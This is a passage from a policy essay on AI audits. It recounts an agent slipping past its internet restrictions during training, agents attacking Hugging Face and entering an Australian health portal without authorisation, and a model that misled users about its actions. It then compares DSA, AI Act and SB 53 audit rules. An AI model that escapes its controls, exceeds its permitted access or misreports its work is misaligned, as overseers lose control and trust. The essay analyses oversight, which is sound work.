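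The August repairs were tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and used it to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring caught this about 15 minutes later and that a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. In July, by comparison, the agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover their attack.

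Stopping the agent took much longer. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was in the most serious category, OpenAI's August rule gave them 30 minutes. OpenAI also found earlier cases in which agents had used the same kind of gap and its monitoring had rated the event as too minor. Sometimes the system classified the agent as not having got out because it had not received the information it was trying to get.

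OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own systems again to look for other gaps. It added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent this kind of escape, and decided not to resume training the model involved. The response was broader than in early July, when OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests within days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

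OpenAI was also learning that the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern, a subject the investigation had excluded. By late September it had notified dozens of organisations that its agents had bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems. In one case, an agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, eight days before the period the investigators could examine began. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. These cases appear to have been less severe than the Hugging Face attack, but the investigation might have revealed the pattern sooner if the agreement had included a few more questions.

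Soon afterwards OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model sometimes misled users about what it had done or carried on without checking with them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment standards can stop a product, although OpenAI both set the standards and decided that the model had failed them.

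### Three dismissals

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI as saying that all three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said that its internal investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in public, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported that the allegations included giving confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports did not identify the material or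 the organisation.

The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but had not specified what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and denied leaking its intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

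The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it cannot disclose without exposing confidential information or private employment matters. But the dismissals could damage future investigations even if they were justified. Wijk and colleagues depended on nine researchers who were willing to answer questions, and an employee who does not know what Korbak did wrong may decide it is safest to say very little.

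The letter urged OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. It also asked the company to keep its September promise to embed outside auditors, as thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and on 9 October it announced that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts could let the assessors test OpenAI's repairs, which would correct the main weakness of the August investigation. The assessors would still need employees to feel free to tell them which repairs were not working.

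## Rules on what a developer must do after an adverse audit

OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors are voluntary, so it can negotiate what happens when an assessor finds a failure. A law can settle this in advance by requiring a reply, a repair by a certain date, a check on the repair, publication of the finding, or a halt until the organisation has fixed the problem. Most existing rules require only some of these.

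### Comply or explain under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, including paying for an outside audit every year. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so these audits now apply to OpenAI too.

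The auditor grades compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends fixes. Under Article 37(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform then has one month to adopt a report setting out what it will do. A platform that rejects a recommendation must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures, a kind of duty lawyers call "comply or explain".

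Most services audited under the Digital Services Act receive an overall negative opinion. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms itself, puts the share at 84% in 2024 and 83% (19 of 23) in 2025 in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives a higher figure for 2024, 18 of 19, perhaps because it includes services on which the auditor gave no overall opinion.

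The overall opinion is a poor guide for regulators, however, because a single negative grade makes it negative, so almost every service fails. Among individual obligations, the share of negative grades fell from 11% to 6%. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the auditor EY found that Google's five services had met 331 of 352 obligations, yet all five failed overall. A service with 70 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each would have about a 1% chance (0.94⁷⁰) of avoiding a negative grade.

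Google says it has repaired 18 of its 21 negative findings. It fixed 11 during the audit year, in time for EY to assess them, and seven after the period EY examined. The repair rate is therefore 86% by Google's count and 52% if only assessed repairs count, a gap like the one in the invented audit. Nine of the 11 assessed repairs related to the previous year's audit, so the yearly cycle did work as a retest. Some of the failures were clerical. For instance, YouTube had not published 24 of its 33 sets of terms in all the EU's official languages.

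### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X accepted many of FTI's small recommendations, such as repairing a faulty route through its help pages. FTI also told X to "consider" putting an email address on its contact page, and X decided against it after considering it.

X refused the more demanding recommendations. FTI had found a high risk that children would lie about their age and see unsuitable material, and recommended stronger age checks. X replied that few minors used the service, that the act does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to check ages, and that it would wait for the Commission's guidance. These were reasonable arguments in 2024, but the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. Most companies now compare themselves with the guidelines, but *5 Things to Know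 About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) lists no passage about them in X's latest risk assessment.

FTI also wanted X to assess the risks of each of its recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see. X refused because the Commission was already investigating the same duties and might disagree with FTI. X then hired a different auditor, BDO. Albert (2025) points out in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that BDO belongs to an industry group that often advises auditors not to judge matters under investigation.

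X (2025) reported that BDO gave no opinion on ten obligations, including risk assessment, and made no recommendations on the others. X therefore had no recommendations to carry out or refuse. For 14 obligations, BDO checked only the design of X's procedures because it saw no case that had triggered the obligation. One was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and it is surprising that a service of X's size had no such case in ten months.

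Auditors say they can't judge matters under Commission investigation because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Scott and Jahangir report that in the 2026 audits, KPMG declined to assess TikTok's protection of minors for this reason, and Deloitte left out seven risks at the online shop Shein. A company under investigation therefore faces more pressure from the regulator but less from its auditor.

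A comply-or-explain rule lets an organisation reject bad advice, but someone has to decide whether its explanation is good enough. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years running, and the site still refuses to check ages throughout. The Commission can step in, but it is slow. By KPMG's count, it had concluded three of 15 investigations by the end of 2025, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

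That fine was the €120 million X received in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and the duties that followed are much stricter. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X six months from July 2026 to improve its advertising database and researchers' access to data. An outside auditor will then assess the changes, and X must fully implement any recommendations. The Commission's advisory board thought the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it but clarified several points that X must take into account.

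### Hiring tools and accounting firms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with automated software to have an outside auditor test it for bias, but doesn't require them to fix any bias the audit finds. The audit must have been done within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. Under this law, the employer can publish that ratio and keep using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

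Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover their software, according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), which cites *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or were not using covered software. An employer with an embarrassing result has an obvious reason to conclude that the law does not apply.

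Enforcement has done little to correct this. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's own auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms in the US, withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls for 12 months, then publishes them if it decides the firm hasn't dealt with them. In 2011 it published such criticisms of Deloitte, one of the four largest firms. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix problems on time, but when they do, their clients may never learn that the controls were weak.

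This approach would suit some AI safeguards, because publishing a weakness before the developer fixes it helps attackers. But twelve months would be far too long. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so a developer could release three more models before the deadline.

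### AI laws and pending bills

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to use them since August 2026. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

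An outside auditor's criticism triggers none of this unless the Commission takes it up. The code of practice that many developers have signed under the act requires them to assign responsibility for checking their own risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues explain that each company can choose whether insiders or outsiders do the checking.

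California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't require an independent check that they do. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies interpret their own rules generously, citing monitoring by the Midas Project, a campaign group. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to coding models.

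The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026, and at that rate the company would earn $1 million in under half an hour.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the developer, rather than the regulator, would bear the burden of delay, as with Boeing's production limit. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

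| Rule | Duty to repair | Deadline | Who checks the repair | Pressure on those who do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Repair or explain | One month to reply | The next yearly auditor | Publicity; a possible investigation |
| Local Law 144 | None | None | Nobody | Publicity |
| US accounting inspections | None under this rule, but a reward for repairing | 12 months | The inspecting board | The board publishes its criticism |
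| AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, if the Commission requests it | Depends on the request | The Commission | Fines; removal from the market |
| SB 53 | None after an audit, since it requires no audit | None | Nobody independent | Fines for breaking the company's own framework |

### Stopping work that nobody understands

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, want a failed audit to stop the work it concerns. They worry that AI writes so much of a developer's code that the people responsible no longer understand it. In open-source AI projects, they counted the human review comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for code with detectable AI use and to 46% for other code, so reviewers seem to be giving less attention to both. Open-source projects may differ from the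 leading companies, which do not publish such figures.

In a comprehension audit, outside experts working inside the company choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and spend perhaps 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Staff can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They get too little notice to learn the material from scratch. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what the team did and why. They don't have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands.

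An audit can be in one of six states:

| State | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Pass | Nothing, though auditors may suggest improvements |
| Conditional pass | Correct a less critical gap by a deadline, with a named manager responsible |
| Failure | Pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, and make an executive responsible for repair by a deadline |
| Unable to assess | Observe the same restrictions until the meeting takes place |
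| Appeal pending | Keep any restrictions in place unless it completes the repair or a review board changes them |
| Remediation verified | Nothing more; the restrictions end |

If a team fails repeatedly or on a critical system, the company would suspend its authority to release anything. It would also have to roll back affected releases and add safeguards. These rules cover more of the process from finding a failure to closing it than any law in the earlier table, because they combine an owner, a deadline, a halt and a follow-up check.

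The number of audits needed to detect a problem depends on how common it is. By the same formula as for clean retests, if a team fails to understand 25% of its work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails to understand 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. At 25%, the 17 audits would find about four failures on average, and each would halt releases. This would give managers a strong reason to keep their staff informed, but also to press auditors for a conditional pass, which does not automatically pause releases.

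The proposal's weakest point is enforcement. Auditors would monitor the pauses, but the company's own engineering and research leaders would enforce them. Nobody has tried the method yet, and the first trial that Bodkin and colleagues suggest would not bind the company to restrict anything. The method also tests only understanding, so the engineers at the invented chemistry company could explain exactly why their filter misses split requests, pass the audit, and leave the filter as it is. Bodkin and colleagues present comprehension audits as an addition to technical safeguards, not a replacement.

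OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which is the kind these audits would need. Anthropic has also called on governments to require such access. Neither pledge includes testing whether staff understand their work, and access alone does not oblige a developer to fix the problems an evaluator finds.

### Investigating causes

A developer can meet a deadline by fixing the wrong problem. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log serious incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

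METR wants investigators to judge whether the planned repairs would reliably address the cause, the question that OpenAI's terms excluded. Investigators would need to run the models involved, recreate the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. They could also test a suspected cause by removing part of the training data and studying how the behaviour changes. If agents trained without the suspect data still attacked other systems, the developer would have to look for another explanation.

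A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests shorter investigations first to establish basic facts. A regulator could require an immediate halt to the risky activity, a preliminary report within days, and a full investigation before the activity resumes. METR's proposal does not give investigators the power to impose a halt.

### Objections and replies

Cost is a serious objection because auditors would have to keep repeating their work. Gomez and colleagues judge that audits of a model's own behaviour are the most expensive kind and go out of date fastest, because models and attack methods change. Audits of access controls, monitoring and incident response stay current longer and can be done by less specialised staff. They are also useful, since OpenAI's trouble in July involved alerts that staff did not escalate and an internal service that agents could exploit. A developer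 on a tight budget could audit these systems regularly and save the behavioural audits for major changes to a model. The cost of pausing a release is harder to avoid, but it is also the main reason a developer would make the repair quickly.

Developers can also object that auditors might leak their secrets. Gomez and colleagues accept that deeper access produces better audits but also greater security risks. They suggest giving auditors different levels of access, setting time limits, and having them examine the most sensitive material in a secure environment. Bodkin and colleagues would send the full report to those responsible for governance, possibly including regulators, and allow a redacted public version. This would protect most secrets, but the public would still have to trust the auditor, as it did with METR's redacted study of Anthropic.

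Finding competent and independent auditors may be harder. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors with specialist technical knowledge and months of access to the company. They acknowledge that few organisations can supply such people, and that those organisations mostly rely on developers for access. Even large accounting firms struggled with the first Digital Services Act audits. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticised gaps in the audits' coverage and the auditors' reluctance to interpret the law. More training would make auditors more competent but not more independent. Bodkin and colleagues' strongest answer to conflicts of interest is a mandatory audit by someone the developer has not chosen, which would have prevented X from replacing FTI with a more cautious firm.

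The evidence for box-ticking is strong. Jin and colleagues examined five audits of software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. The auditing standard was partly meant to make laboratories restrict their use of the software where tests showed it failed. All five audits could count as compliant, yet none set such restrictions. The standard often required laboratories to "address" or "consider" an issue, which they could do with little or no testing. Five audits are a small sample, but the consequences can be serious. One American court treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the software's results as evidence.

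Gallagher makes a similar argument about AI companies. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy the law, with fewer firm commitments than its existing safety policy. The framework required so little that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Gallagher therefore wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, as in American accounting. But the policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to know the best standards.

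Gallagher describes a compromise, proposed by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government sets the results it wants and licenses private bodies to work out the technical methods. For the nerve-agent filter, a regulator could set the highest acceptable failure rate and let a licensed tester choose new requests for each test. To comply, the company would have to keep the failure rate within that limit, not just consider an improvement.
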